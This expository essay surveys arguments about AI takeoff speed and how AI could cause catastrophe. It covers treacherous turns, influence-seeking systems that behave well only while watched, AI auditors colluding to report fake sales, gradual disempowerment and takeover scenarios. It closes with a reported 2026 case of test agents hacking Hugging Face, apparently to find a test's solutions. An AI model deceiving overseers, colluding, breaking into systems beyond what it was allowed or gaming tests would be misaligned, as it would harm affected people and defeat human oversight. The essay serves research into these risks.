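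Christiano also denies that self-improvement begins at a threshold. He expects AI to get gradually better at AI research, working much as human researchers do. By the time it can double the pace of AI research, he thinks, it should also be able to greatly speed up alignment research. He concedes that this doesn't solve the problem, since AI researchers, like human ones, might fail at alignment. But his argument weakens the claim that self-improvement quickly makes AI dangerous while safety research stays at a human pace.

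He responds to the evolutionary analogy by arguing that animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can shape an AI's training deliberately. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would probably be friendly throughout the current range of human behaviour, though their friendliness might break down far beyond it. He also expects developers to keep training their systems as ability rises, so no system has to go from safe conditions to dangerous ones in a single leap.

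Christiano's argument depends on how long the weaker systems exist. In a five-year takeoff, they could spread through the economy, strengthen its defences and reveal their faults. A five-week takeoff would still produce weaker systems, but each might exist for only a few days inside one company, so the outside world would change very little before the dangerous system arrived.

### Whether gradual progress removes the critical try

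Some reviewers of the 2025 book thought its argument depended on a sudden jump in ability. Clara Collier objected in the magazine *Asterisk* that the claim of a single chance requires a very rapid leap, which the book does little to establish. If ability rises in small steps, each new system closely resembles one that developers have already studied. Defenders of the book answered that even if ability rises gradually, some system will still be the first able to defeat humanity.

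The defenders are right that if some AI will eventually be able to take over, there must be a first one that can. But this doesn't show that the first critical try is likely to fail, because developers might be well prepared if that AI is only slightly more capable than the one before it.

A misaligned system that would lose a conflict with humans does better by behaving well, but a slightly stronger one that would win has no such incentive. Bostrom called this change in behaviour a "treacherous turn". Tests on the weaker system would then give false reassurance about the stronger one, even if the two were almost equally capable. Christiano thinks researchers can study this kind of deception in advance, and that solving it would let them see and study the remaining problems.

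The AI also risks failing in its first takeover attempt. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay asked whether that attempt would be as likely to go wrong as any other first attempt. If a misaligned system overestimated its strength and failed, the attempt would be a warning shot. Another reader doubted that a failed attempt would lead people to prevent later ones for long.

Gradual progress could also change who is able to take over. Carlsmith distinguishes a single AI agent that could take over on its own from a group that could do it by coordinating. He thinks people might avoid the first situation by distributing power widely and continually improving their defences, so that the rest of the world is always stronger than any one agent. But the best defence against a superintelligent hacker may be another superintelligent system, and the best defence against an army that uses AI may be another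 such army. The defending systems might then be able to take over together even if none could alone.

He considers this collective advantage harder to avoid. Developers might still prevent it by denying the systems any private way to communicate, or by relying on non-agentic software for defence. People could also lose power to AI systems that never coordinate, if many of them seized resources within a short period, for example during a war. If the same attempts were spread over years, people would have more time to deal with each one before the next.

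A gradual takeoff may not keep power distributed either. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that one actor could gain a decisive lead. His later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a soft takeoff much as Christiano does, by comparison with the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times that revolution's pace, a one-year lead over rivals equals 10 to 100 years of Industrial Revolution progress.

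In the review, Kokotajlo reported that a key argument in his original essay had an important flaw, and he presented an improved version. Critics can also question the assumption of a one-year lead. If everything speeds up, spying, copying and staff moves between companies may speed up too, and rivals might trail by only a few weeks.

The argument for a brief, decisive episode assumes either that the leading developer keeps its lead or that takeoff is too short for rivals to catch up. It also assumes that safety methods have a substantial chance of failing when developers move from weaker systems to stronger ones. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. The argument that gradual progress would make AI survivable assumes that the weaker systems are visible, widely used, and similar enough to the dangerous ones for their faults to be informative. It also assumes that developers have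 enough time between systems to act on what they learn.

### A chain in which every link must be fast

Even a superintelligent AI with harmful goals might need a long time to cause a catastrophe. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, lists six conditions for a fast catastrophe. The table groups these conditions into five links. Luuk defines "fast" as minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" as months to years.

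| Link in the chain | What would make it fast | What would slow or break it |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligent system exists | The chain takes this as given | Nobody builds one |
| It has the knowledge it needs | The knowledge already exists, or the system can get it from tests on computers | It needs physical experiments |
| It turns knowledge into control | It can reach critical systems through software alone | Several people must approve, or someone must turn a physical key |
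| Knowledge and control together make it able to cause a catastrophe | This follows at once in Luuk's model | The system lacks one of the two |
| It uses that ability to cause harm | It is misaligned and acts immediately | It is aligned, or it waits |

If all the links hold and are fast, a rapid catastrophe follows. Suppose a superintelligence exists and each of the other four links has a 70 percent chance of being fast if the ones before it are. The chance that all four are fast is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. This figure is only an illustration, and it leaves out other routes to a fast catastrophe, since Luuk acknowledges that his conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, an experiment could accidentally start a destructive process that nobody can stop.

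He objects mainly to the link from intelligence to knowledge. He defines intelligence as skill at choosing which hypotheses to test. A more intelligent system wastes fewer tests, but each test takes just as long. In drug research, making a compound takes days to weeks, toxicity tests take weeks to months, and clinical trials take years. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. If a takeover required a new physical technology, slow experiments would keep a jump in intelligence from leading quickly to a takeover.

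Luuk illustrates this with a simulation. A simulated researcher picks the best available hypothesis with probability β, which stands for intelligence, and otherwise picks one at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

π = β + (1 − β) × r

Luuk sets β to 0.1 for a regular agent and 0.9 for a superintelligent one. If one hypothesis in ten is productive, their chances of picking a productive one are 0.19 and 0.91, so the superintelligent agent makes discoveries about 4.8 times as fast. If almost none are productive, the ratio approaches its upper limit of 0.9/0.1 = 9. The advantage shrinks as productive hypotheses become more common, and disappears if all of them are productive.

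In the simulation, each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. An agent that always picks the best hypothesis needs about nine tests in a row, which take about 9 units of time if they are digital and about 900 if they are physical. If a physical test took one day, the agent would finish in nine days, which still counts as fast. If it took a month, the agent would need nine months.

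The ceiling of 9 in Luuk's simulation comes from his choice of 0.1 and 0.9, and the number of tests depends on how he built the simulated problem. Neither is an estimate of how real AI would perform. The simulated agent also runs its tests one at a time, and each test evaluates only one hypothesis.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to need far fewer experiments than people do. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that it could learn from less evidence, and that the theoretical limit on how much evidence can reveal is very high, since each bit of information can rule out up to half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Luuk cites an estimate of about 10³³ drug-like molecules. In principle, 110 bits would be enough to single out one of them, because 2¹¹⁰ is about 10³³. A single detailed measurement can yield far more than 110 bits, although most of them may be irrelevant to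 the question.

Some physical delays also exist only to protect people. A new drug needs years of trials to show that it is safe for patients, but a weapon would not need those trials. Luuk's examples from medicine may therefore overstate how long a hostile system would have to wait.

Luuk accepts that the chain can hold without any physical research. A system might gain control of an existing weapon, or do decisive damage entirely through computers, where tests are quick. He therefore recommends extra approvals and physical barriers for critical actions. In the digital simulation, adding authorisation delays at ten points cut the superintelligent agent's advantage over the regular agent from 8.6 times to 2.8 times.

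Such barriers help only if the system can't get around them. Luuk concedes that if every complex system has a flaw that a superintelligence would find in time, barriers are futile and only alignment can provide protection. He doesn't think superintelligence guarantees that barriers will fail, because the system would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw before people could respond. He also notes that companies face commercial pressure to let AI do more and to remove approvals that slow it down.

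The chain starts with an existing superintelligence, so it does not imply a slow takeoff. Much AI research is writing and testing software, which is closer to Luuk's digital case than to drug development. AI ability might therefore rise in weeks but take years to turn into control of factories, laboratories and weapons. The danger could then last long after takeoff, and people would have time to respond only if they recognised the threat and could still shut the system down.

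### What would end the danger

The knowledge and chips that made the first critical try possible will still exist after the world survives it. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects that two years after one actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. If each of the six actors had to pass its own critical try, with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. If all six used the same safety method, and the only uncertainty was whether it works, that chance would stay close to 10 percent.

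Yudkowsky concludes that the first actor with an aligned system must use it for a "pivotal act", something powerful enough to stop anyone else from building a misaligned one. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a rough measure of the power required. He thinks no system weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. In his account, the leading project therefore can't avoid the first critical try, because it would have to run a dangerous system to stop others from building a misaligned one.

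Christiano argues that the outcome doesn't have to depend on a single act. Aligned systems could gradually lower the risk by improving alignment research, showing people convincingly that the danger is real, and using up the opportunities that a misaligned system would need to grow explosively. He also thinks governments would see a company with overwhelming power as a threat to their existence, so trying to end the danger with a pivotal act could itself cause a conflict.

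If no one system dominates, an institution would have to keep the hazard low. *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and many co-authors, proposes that the United States and China be highly transparent about their AI research, to avoid a race and delay superintelligence. Such an arrangement might also help after a takeoff if it let each country check that nobody was building a dangerous system. It would have to last as long as anyone could build such a system.

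The institution need not make every later system perfectly safe, but the risk from each new system would have to fall fast enough for the sum of those risks to stay finite, as with a hazard rate over time. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2026 essay noted that independent risks that shrink only as 1/n on the nth try still lead to eventual disaster.

The spike in risk is therefore brief only if it leaves the survivors with either an AI system they control or an institution that keeps later risks low. Otherwise, risk remains elevated.

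## How a gradual takeoff spreads the danger over many trials and slow losses

In a gradual takeoff, developers release many generations of AI over several years, and companies, governments and armies put each one to work. Each new generation and each large deployment is a trial, because it might lead to an irreversible loss of human control. The chance of that is close to zero until a system becomes able to take control, which is the first critical try, and may be substantial at every trial afterwards. People could also lose control without any single trial going wrong, by handing over power in steps that each look harmless.

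### Adding up the trials

Let p1 be the chance of catastrophe at the first trial, p2 the chance at the second if the world survives the first, and so on. As with the slices of time in the hazard formula, the chances of getting through each trial multiply, so the total risk is

P = 1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)…

Twenty releases with a 2 percent risk each give 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 percent. A hundred such releases give about 87 percent.

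Taking smaller steps does not by itself lower the total risk. If developers make forty small advances instead of twenty larger ones, and each carries a 1 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 2 percent, the total risk is still about 33 percent. A gradual takeoff has a lower total only if halving the size of each step more than halves its risk, for instance because developers learn something from each release that makes the next one safer.

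If each release is a tenth less risky than the one before, so that the risks of catastrophe run 2 percent, 1.8 percent, 1.62 percent and so on, twenty releases carry a total risk of about 16 percent, and even an endless series would carry only about 18 percent. If the risk also starts at 2 percent but grows by a tenth with each release, the twentieth release carries a risk of about 12 percent and the total for all twenty is about 70 percent.

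The risk per release could rise if people pay less attention to each one. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. But AI may take over the work of fitting AI to new fields. Late in a gradual takeoff, there might be thousands of deployments a year that no person has examined closely.

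### When one flaw runs through many systems

The 33 percent figure applies only if the releases are independent. If all twenty depend on one safety method with a 2 percent chance of a fatal hidden flaw, the total risk is only 2 percent, as in the earlier example of six actors sharing one method. In the formula, p1 is 2 percent and every later p is zero.

Reality probably lies between these extremes. For example, there might be a 10 percent chance that the safety method is faulty, and a faulty method might fail on one release in five. At the outset, each release considered alone carries a 2 percent risk, as before, but the total risk over twenty releases is about 10 percent. After ten safe releases, the chance that the method is faulty drops to about 1.2 percent.

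Correlation lowers the total risk in these examples because one failure is enough for a catastrophe. It raises the risk if the world can survive a few failures but not many at once. Imagine that twenty AI systems run different parts of the economy, and that each has a 2 percent chance of failing in a crisis. People can cope with four failures but not with five. If the systems fail independently, the chance of five or more failures is about 1 in 26,000. If a shared flaw makes all of them fail or none, the chance is 2 percent, more than 500 times as high. The shared flaw also cuts the chance of at least one failure from 33 percent to 2 percent, so people would lose the small failures that might have warned them.

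AI systems are likely to share flaws because training a large model costs far more than running another copy of it. A developer with one good model can sell millions of copies and then build its successor with much the same data and methods. The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger argued in 2020 that advanced AI systems would probably be so similar that either most would be aligned or most would not. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) uses the term "foundational imprints" for early choices about data and training that leave lasting traces in later models.

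Similar behaviour can also appear in models from different companies. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes took on a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users and journalists wrote about it, and their accounts ended up in the training data for later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few lines of prompting can make models from other companies behave like Sydney. The harm was small, but the case suggests that a long record of safe releases by several companies contains fewer independent trials than it appears to. Such a record would be especially weak evidence about a flaw that appears only in conditions no system has yet encountered, such as a war.

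*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a way that many AI systems could fail together even without a common ancestor. Training tries out many systems and keeps those that perform well. A system that wants influence for its own sake will also perform well, because good behaviour is the best way to gain influence while people are watching. If people then give more responsibility to the systems that seem trustworthy, they reward the appearance of trustworthiness. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but finds it very plausible that it would by default.

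At first, these systems make themselves useful. Occasionally one fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and people respond by tightening the rules. Christiano warns that if people are good at stopping small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to alert them to the larger danger.

Eventually the economy depends on so many automated systems that people could not recover if a large share of them failed together. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to cooperate, since they may gain more from the aftermath of a collapse than from continued good behaviour. Christiano thinks the collapse would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The first few failures would create unfamiliar conditions for the other systems, causing more of them to fail.

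The failures are linked because all the systems face the same change in incentives at about the same time, and because each failure makes the next more likely. Buying AI from several developers would protect a country against a flaw in one model, but not against such a cascade. A decade of apparently separate trials could end in a single collapse that lasts days or weeks.

### Losing control without a decisive event

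In principle, a catastrophe with no single dramatic event can still be dated to the point when people can no longer recover control. That point may come years before they suffer any obvious harm.

Christiano's other story in *What failure looks like* is about goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning is good at tasks where a system can try many strategies and quickly see which ones work. It can learn to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because votes can be counted. It is much harder to train a system to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants. A police force can train AI to reduce the number of reported crimes, but the AI could do this by discouraging people from reporting them.

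In this story, AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want gradually gain power. For a while, people notice when a measure has gone wrong and improve it. As the world becomes more complex, they need AI to make the corrections too, and that AI also pursues something measurable. Eventually, millions of systems resist attempts at reform, each protecting its own score. Christiano doesn't identify a point of no return, and thinks there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone wrong.

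In a 2023 classification of AI risks that Kulveit and colleagues quote, the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell describe companies that replace their staff with AI to work faster. This process requires only trade, not manipulation. An automated company can complete a deal more quickly with another automated company than with one that has to wait for its managers, so every company that automates makes the remaining human-run companies less attractive as partners.

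Automated companies do more and more of their business with one another until they form what Critch and Russell call a "production web", in which they supply everything the others need and buy everything the others make. The companies then don't need human workers or customers, so they have no commercial reason to protect people. People might die because the companies pollute the environment, use up resources such as farmland and drinking water, or fight one another.

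A closed web makes the loss irreversible only if people have also lost the power to enforce a government order for the companies to stop. Critch (2024) put the chance of extinction through this kind of gradual handover at 50 percent, and assigned 40 of those percentage points to the years 2030 to 2040. He expected the last survivors to die between 2040 and 2050. These numbers are one researcher's judgement, but they illustrate how a period of high hazard can come up to two decades before the last deaths.

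Kulveit and colleagues offer a reason why governments might not stop the process. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot work without them. In the United States, labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output. A government that depends on taxes from workers has a reason to educate them and listen to them. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

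If AI does the work, generates tax revenue through its owners' profits and staffs the security forces, the pressure on states to serve their citizens disappears. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens because they don't need to tax them. Culture could change in the same way. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited because a movement that destroys its followers dies out. An ideology that AI systems spread among themselves would not depend on the survival of its human followers.

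In this account, people gradually become dispensable, and the losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers use the profits to influence laws and public opinion, which lets them replace more workers. Remedies can make matters worse. If a government taxes AI companies and gives every citizen an income, people can still buy food, but they now depend on the government, which no longer needs them.

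Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than ever but have less and less say, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The loss becomes irreversible when people no longer have enough resources or influence to reverse it. Kulveit and colleagues list finding such thresholds as an open research question.

All of this can happen without any AI system disobeying. Citizens may lose influence over companies and ministries even if each organization's AI does exactly what the organization wants. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that aligning each system with the people who run it would not be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional, arising among many agents, and non-linear, meaning that small failures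 can interact to produce a very large one. Testing models one at a time is unlikely to reveal this kind of danger.

A slow loss can also end in sudden collapse. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risk, which comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, from accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The philosopher Toby Ord, by contrast, defines an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event.

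In Kasirzadeh's illustration, set in 2040, AI has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that no longer trust one another cannot organise a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

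Societies become more fragile over the course of a gradual takeoff, because each disruption uses up some of the capacity they need to absorb the next. In one political feedback loop, surveillance provokes resistance, and governments respond with more surveillance. The collapse becomes irreversible when a shock arrives that people could have survived twenty years earlier.

Suppose, for illustration, that one serious shock occurs every year. If each has a 0.1 percent chance of causing permanent collapse, the risk over twenty years is about 2 percent. If society becomes more fragile and that chance rises by 0.1 percentage points a year, reaching 2 percent in the twentieth year, the total risk is about 19 percent, even though the shocks are no worse. Developers could be making every new AI system safer while the world becomes less able to cope with a failure.

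Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows that a shock in one region can quickly affect all the others. But most economies recovered, so it is poor evidence that such a shock could do permanent damage. Her argument for permanent damage relies on the earlier erosion going much further than it had by 2020.

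### Whether slow loss needs a gradual takeoff

Researchers often associate these stories with a gradual takeoff. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven well-known scenarios by speed, by whether one system or many end up in control, and by the systems' goals.

| Scenario | Sudden jump in ability? | Who ends up in control | When it becomes irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
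| Brain in a box (the classic superintelligence story) | Yes | One system | After its intelligence explosion |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Yes, over several months | Several systems | By about the second year |
| What failure looks like, part I (Christiano) | No | Many systems | At no clear point |
| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | No | Many systems | Sooner than in part I |
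| Production web (Critch) | No | Many systems | Sooner still |
| What failure looks like, part II (Christiano) | No | Many systems | During a war, disaster or other crisis |
| Soft takeoff leads to decisive strategic advantage (Kokotajlo) | No | One system | When it can defeat all opposition |

Clarke and Martin use "speed" to mean whether AI ability jumps much faster than past progress would suggest, so a smooth but very steep six-month takeoff would count as slow in their table.

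The flash economy scenario is a faster version of the production web that ends in the same loss. Several AI systems become superintelligent within months and agree to divide up the Earth and the space above it. Each runs a large part of some industry to maximise output. In the first year, people enjoy free housing and food. By the second, they depend completely on the machine economy, countries that try to slow it down fall behind, and the factories are too well defended for anyone to shut them down.

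The pace of the loss depends on how quickly AI labour spreads through the economy. Suppose automated companies start with 1 percent of all business, and the ratio of their business to that of human-run companies doubles at regular intervals. Their share reaches about 7 percent after three doublings, 56 percent after seven, and more than 99 percent after fourteen. The change takes about fourteen years if the ratio doubles every year, and fourteen months if it doubles every month. Their share stays between 10 and 90 percent, when the change is obvious but not complete, for a little over six years in the first case and six months in the second.

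Some parts of the process would probably be hard to compress, because building power stations and factories takes time, and so does rewriting laws. By contrast, Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to speed up cultural change, which would leave people less time to develop defences against harmful ideas. Kasirzadeh's scenario depends on AI spreading too quickly for workers to adjust.

A very fast takeoff could leave no time for slow loss. If one system takes control within weeks, AI never spreads widely enough for companies and governments to stop needing people. Christiano expects much the same problems in that case, but inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. Slow loss therefore requires only that AI spreads through society before any system can take over alone. That can happen after a fast takeoff if no single system dominates, and it may not happen during a gradual one. In Kokotajlo's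 scenario, progress is continuous and many systems share the economy until one pulls ahead and defeats the rest.

Clarke and Martin also found that the length of a slow loss depends on how well the systems' goals match what people want. If the systems maximise something crude, such as output, they start to harm people early, which makes warning shots more likely but brings the point of no return closer. If their goals capture much of what people care about, the world looks good for longer. In "Another (outer) alignment failure story", a factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report sales that never happened, and people respond by monitoring both more closely. Such fixes might solve the problem, or they might only teach the systems to hide their failures better, which would postpone the danger until the systems are more powerful.

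Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers, asking them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among possible causes. On average, the researchers gave 18 percent to part I of Christiano's account, 16 percent to part II, 16 percent to the classic superintelligence story, 26 percent to war and misuse, and 25 percent to other causes. The survey dates from 2021 or earlier, and its figures are opinions about overlapping scenarios, but they show that the researchers took slow loss about as seriously as sudden takeover.

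### Whether people would notice and turn back

The main objection to the slow-loss scenarios is that people would see what was happening and reverse it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, raises this objection against the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. He says both describe many feedback effects, but only ones that make the danger worse, and leave out the organised resistance that disruptive technology has often met.

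The Luddites, English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. More recently, American screenwriters went on strike partly to demand rules about AI. Jedlička adds that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He concedes that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI.

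The usual reply is that each step toward the loss benefits whoever takes it. Suppose each of ten companies gains 5 units of profit if it hands its decisions to AI. Each handover also weakens people's control of the economy, and each of the ten owners loses 1 unit as a result. An owner who automates gains 5 and loses 1 from her own handover, so she is 4 units better off than if she had held back, whatever the others do. If all ten automate, each gains 5 and loses 10. Every owner could understand this and still automate, because holding back alone would leave her worse off.

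In such a situation, owners who notice the problem still need an agreement that binds all ten, and so do countries. Christiano expects that some states may put on the brakes but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. *The AI systems in part I of the story are NOT "narrow" or "non-agentic"*, which summarises his post, compares giving up the technology to living as the Amish do today, only more extreme, a choice most people never consider.

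People might also notice the danger too late, because the early signs are good. Kulveit and colleagues present a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over more and more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. Christiano thinks people really would get richer for a while, so thoughtful observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything was wrong. Kulveit and colleagues recommend tracking more direct signs, such as AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions.

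Timing matters because people's power to resist would shrink along with their usefulness. A strike works when a company needs its workers, and a revolt can succeed when soldiers sympathise with it. In a gradual takeoff, people might lose this power before they had much proof that they needed to use it. Kulveit and colleagues cite tobacco companies as an industry that used its wealth to shape laws and attitudes. Those companies eventually lost much of their influence, but doctors, courts and voters had remained independent of them. The slow-loss argument is strong to the extent that AI would replace or capture people and institutions like these too.

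Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be the same everywhere. He expects the European Union's tradition of social protection to soften the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to keep tighter control over how AI spreads. Whether this diversity protects humanity depends on how correlated the outcomes are across blocs, just as the danger from many AI releases depends on how correlated their risks are. If the world has five major blocs and each has an independent 50 percent chance of losing control to AI, the chance that all five do is about 3 percent. If competition forces each bloc to copy whichever one hands over the most power, the chance could be 50 percent or higher.

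Resistance could itself be dangerous. Jedlička imagines a conflict between people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people who have lost theirs to it, and he thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could be enough to start one. An early conflict might slow the spread of AI and preserve human control. If it came after armies, banks and power grids had been automated, it could be the kind of crisis in which Christiano expects many systems to fail at once.

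## What extra time can buy

A longer takeoff is safer only if people use the extra months well. In 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord argued that people would. They noted that researchers had spent much more effort on which speed of takeoff was likely than on which was desirable, and they favoured a slow one.

### Better-aimed work, and more of it

People who work on AI safety before takeoff have to guess what advanced AI will look like, so some of their work will address problems that never arise. In a gradual takeoff, researchers would have years to work with the systems they had to make safe, or with similar ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this could make the researchers' work several times more valuable.

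They put more weight on growing concern about the danger. If it looked imminent, public support for safety work might match or exceed support for climate work, and the amount of safety work might grow by a factor of hundreds. This depends on people seeing the danger and drawing the right lesson from it.

Some work also has to happen in sequence. Suppose fixing a flaw takes five experiments, each lasting two months and depending on the result of the one before. The fix takes ten months whether ten people work on it or a thousand, and only three of the experiments fit into a six-month takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected the amount of extra work to matter more than the chance to do it in sequence, but a gradual takeoff provides both.

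They also expected a gradual takeoff to leave several developers with comparable systems, since companies would license copies for many uses and rivals would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether this would be good overall. It would preserve more of the existing balance of power, and a single faulty or deceptive system would be less likely to cause a catastrophe on its own. That protection is weaker if the rival systems share the same flaws.

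### Who does the safety work

In a fast takeoff, the danger might never look much more obvious than it did beforehand. If so, people who were already worried about catastrophe would do most of the alignment research and would have to solve the whole problem themselves.

In a gradual takeoff, weaker systems in ordinary products would show many of the same faults as later, more powerful ones, and companies would work on those faults for commercial reasons. The minority worried about catastrophe would do better to predict which problems industry will neglect. For example, companies would probably need no encouragement to use AI to help people check another AI's answers, because the idea is obvious. It is less clear that they would develop the method far enough to catch a system that was trying to deceive them.

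Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people to push for a gradual takeoff whenever they can influence the speed. But they advised aiming early safety research at a fast takeoff, because extra work matters more where little would otherwise be done.

Suppose a fast takeoff would allow 100 units of safety work and a gradual one 10,000, and that each 1 percent increase in the total improves the odds of avoiding catastrophe by the same amount. One extra unit adds 1 percent in the fast case and 0.01 percent in the gradual case. Even if the chance of a fast takeoff is only 10 percent, a unit aimed at the fast case is worth about eleven times as much as one aimed at the gradual case (0.1 × 1 against 0.9 × 0.01).

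The advice fails if 100 units are far too few, because one more would not help. A reader of the essay similarly asked whether the conclusion depends on how hard alignment is. Another participant replied that the difficulty should change the conclusion only modestly, because no argument about it was robust enough to justify much confidence.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord valued extra time enough to give up other kinds of safety for it. Safety researchers had argued against AI modelled closely on the brain because people would find it hard to understand. Cotton-Barratt and Ord pointed out that such an AI might also find its own design hard to understand, which would make it worse at improving itself. They suggested that people should perhaps prefer brain-like AI for that reason. They also warned that safety researchers who advertise the power of recursive self-improvement might encourage someone to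 try it.

### Learning whether a technology is dangerous

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, the economists Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied a related problem, in which society learns over time whether a new technology is dangerous. They found that the best policy is usually to adopt such a technology slowly at first and faster as confidence in its safety grows.

They also found that if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity, faster growth in productivity can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Using the technology this year would bring a gain of 10 units. There is a 10 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. People will learn next year whether it is, but anyone who has adopted it by then cannot withdraw. If productivity stays about the same, the damage would be 80 units, so the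 expected damage is 8 and adopting now is worthwhile. If productivity doubles within the year, the damage also doubles and the expected damage rises to 16, while this year's gain is still 10, so waiting is better.

Companies that don't bear the full damage the technology causes will adopt it too quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman found that one rule for every sector helps but is generally not enough. They tentatively prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors, according to Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI*.

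In their model, society learns by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) adds learning by doing, in which a developer finds out about a technology by scaling it up. Scaling up might release an irreversible danger, while waiting delays the technology's benefits.

In the model, a regulator and a company don't know whether a technology is good or bad. The company may know more than the regulator, but it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much if things go well. The regulator can observe how far the company has scaled the technology, and the company can never scale it back down.

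Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the regulator should work out the path she would choose herself, given what she knows, and forbid the company to go beyond it at any date. This limit adjusts to news, so it might rise after a quiet year and freeze after a bad surprise.

A limit works well because the company is more willing to take risks than society is. If the company goes as fast as the limit allows, the regulator gets the path she would have chosen. If it goes slower, it probably knows something worrying or wants to wait for news, and society gains from its caution too. The regulator therefore never does worse than she would by steering the technology herself, whatever the company knows and however much its interests differ from society's. She might want to change a different rule once she learned more, but Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that she will still want to keep this one. It is the only rule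 with both properties if the technology has a finite number of levels.

The guarantee is about expected benefits minus harms, so the chance of catastrophe need not be low. It also holds only if the regulator knows how advanced the technology is. That could be difficult for AI, because a company can use a powerful system internally for months before outsiders learn what it can do.

### When the extra time is worth most

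Extra time can also allow fixes. In an extension of their model, Koh and Sanguanmoo let a bad technology turn good at some rate, for instance because researchers develop protection against it. They assume that this becomes no easier, and may become harder, as the technology scales up. If the chance of a fix is 5 percent a month when the technology is at a low level and 1 percent a month at a high level, the chance that the danger remains after a year's pause is 54 percent at the low level and 89 percent at the high one. A pause is therefore worth more if it comes early.

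Many people who write about AI takeoff think extra time is more valuable later than earlier. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so people should be willing to give up some time now to get more later. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* applies the same idea within takeoff, because late in the process going too fast is more dangerous and the AI systems available to help with alignment and government are more capable. A rule that fixes the share of computing power for AI research gains most of its extra time at lower capability levels, which the AI Futures Project counts as a drawback.

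The disagreement depends on whether AI becomes good at safety research before it becomes too dangerous to use for that research. If it does, the best time to slow down is between those two points. Otherwise, people would spend the late months asking systems they can't trust how to make those systems trustworthy.

### The warnings of 2026

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable AI failure that reveals a danger before it becomes irreversible. Many arguments for a gradual takeoff rely on such warnings. A warning shot lowers the risk only if somebody notices the failure, then finds and removes its cause. Other developers have to do the same before any of them builds a more dangerous system.

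In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating internal research models when its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. Some observers called the break-in a landmark in AI's development, according to *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026).

The damage was limited. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the agents were active inside the platform for about two and a half days. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed related to the test, and its investigators believe the agents were looking for the test's solutions instead of solving the task. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that the breach also exposed some private data and internal credentials.

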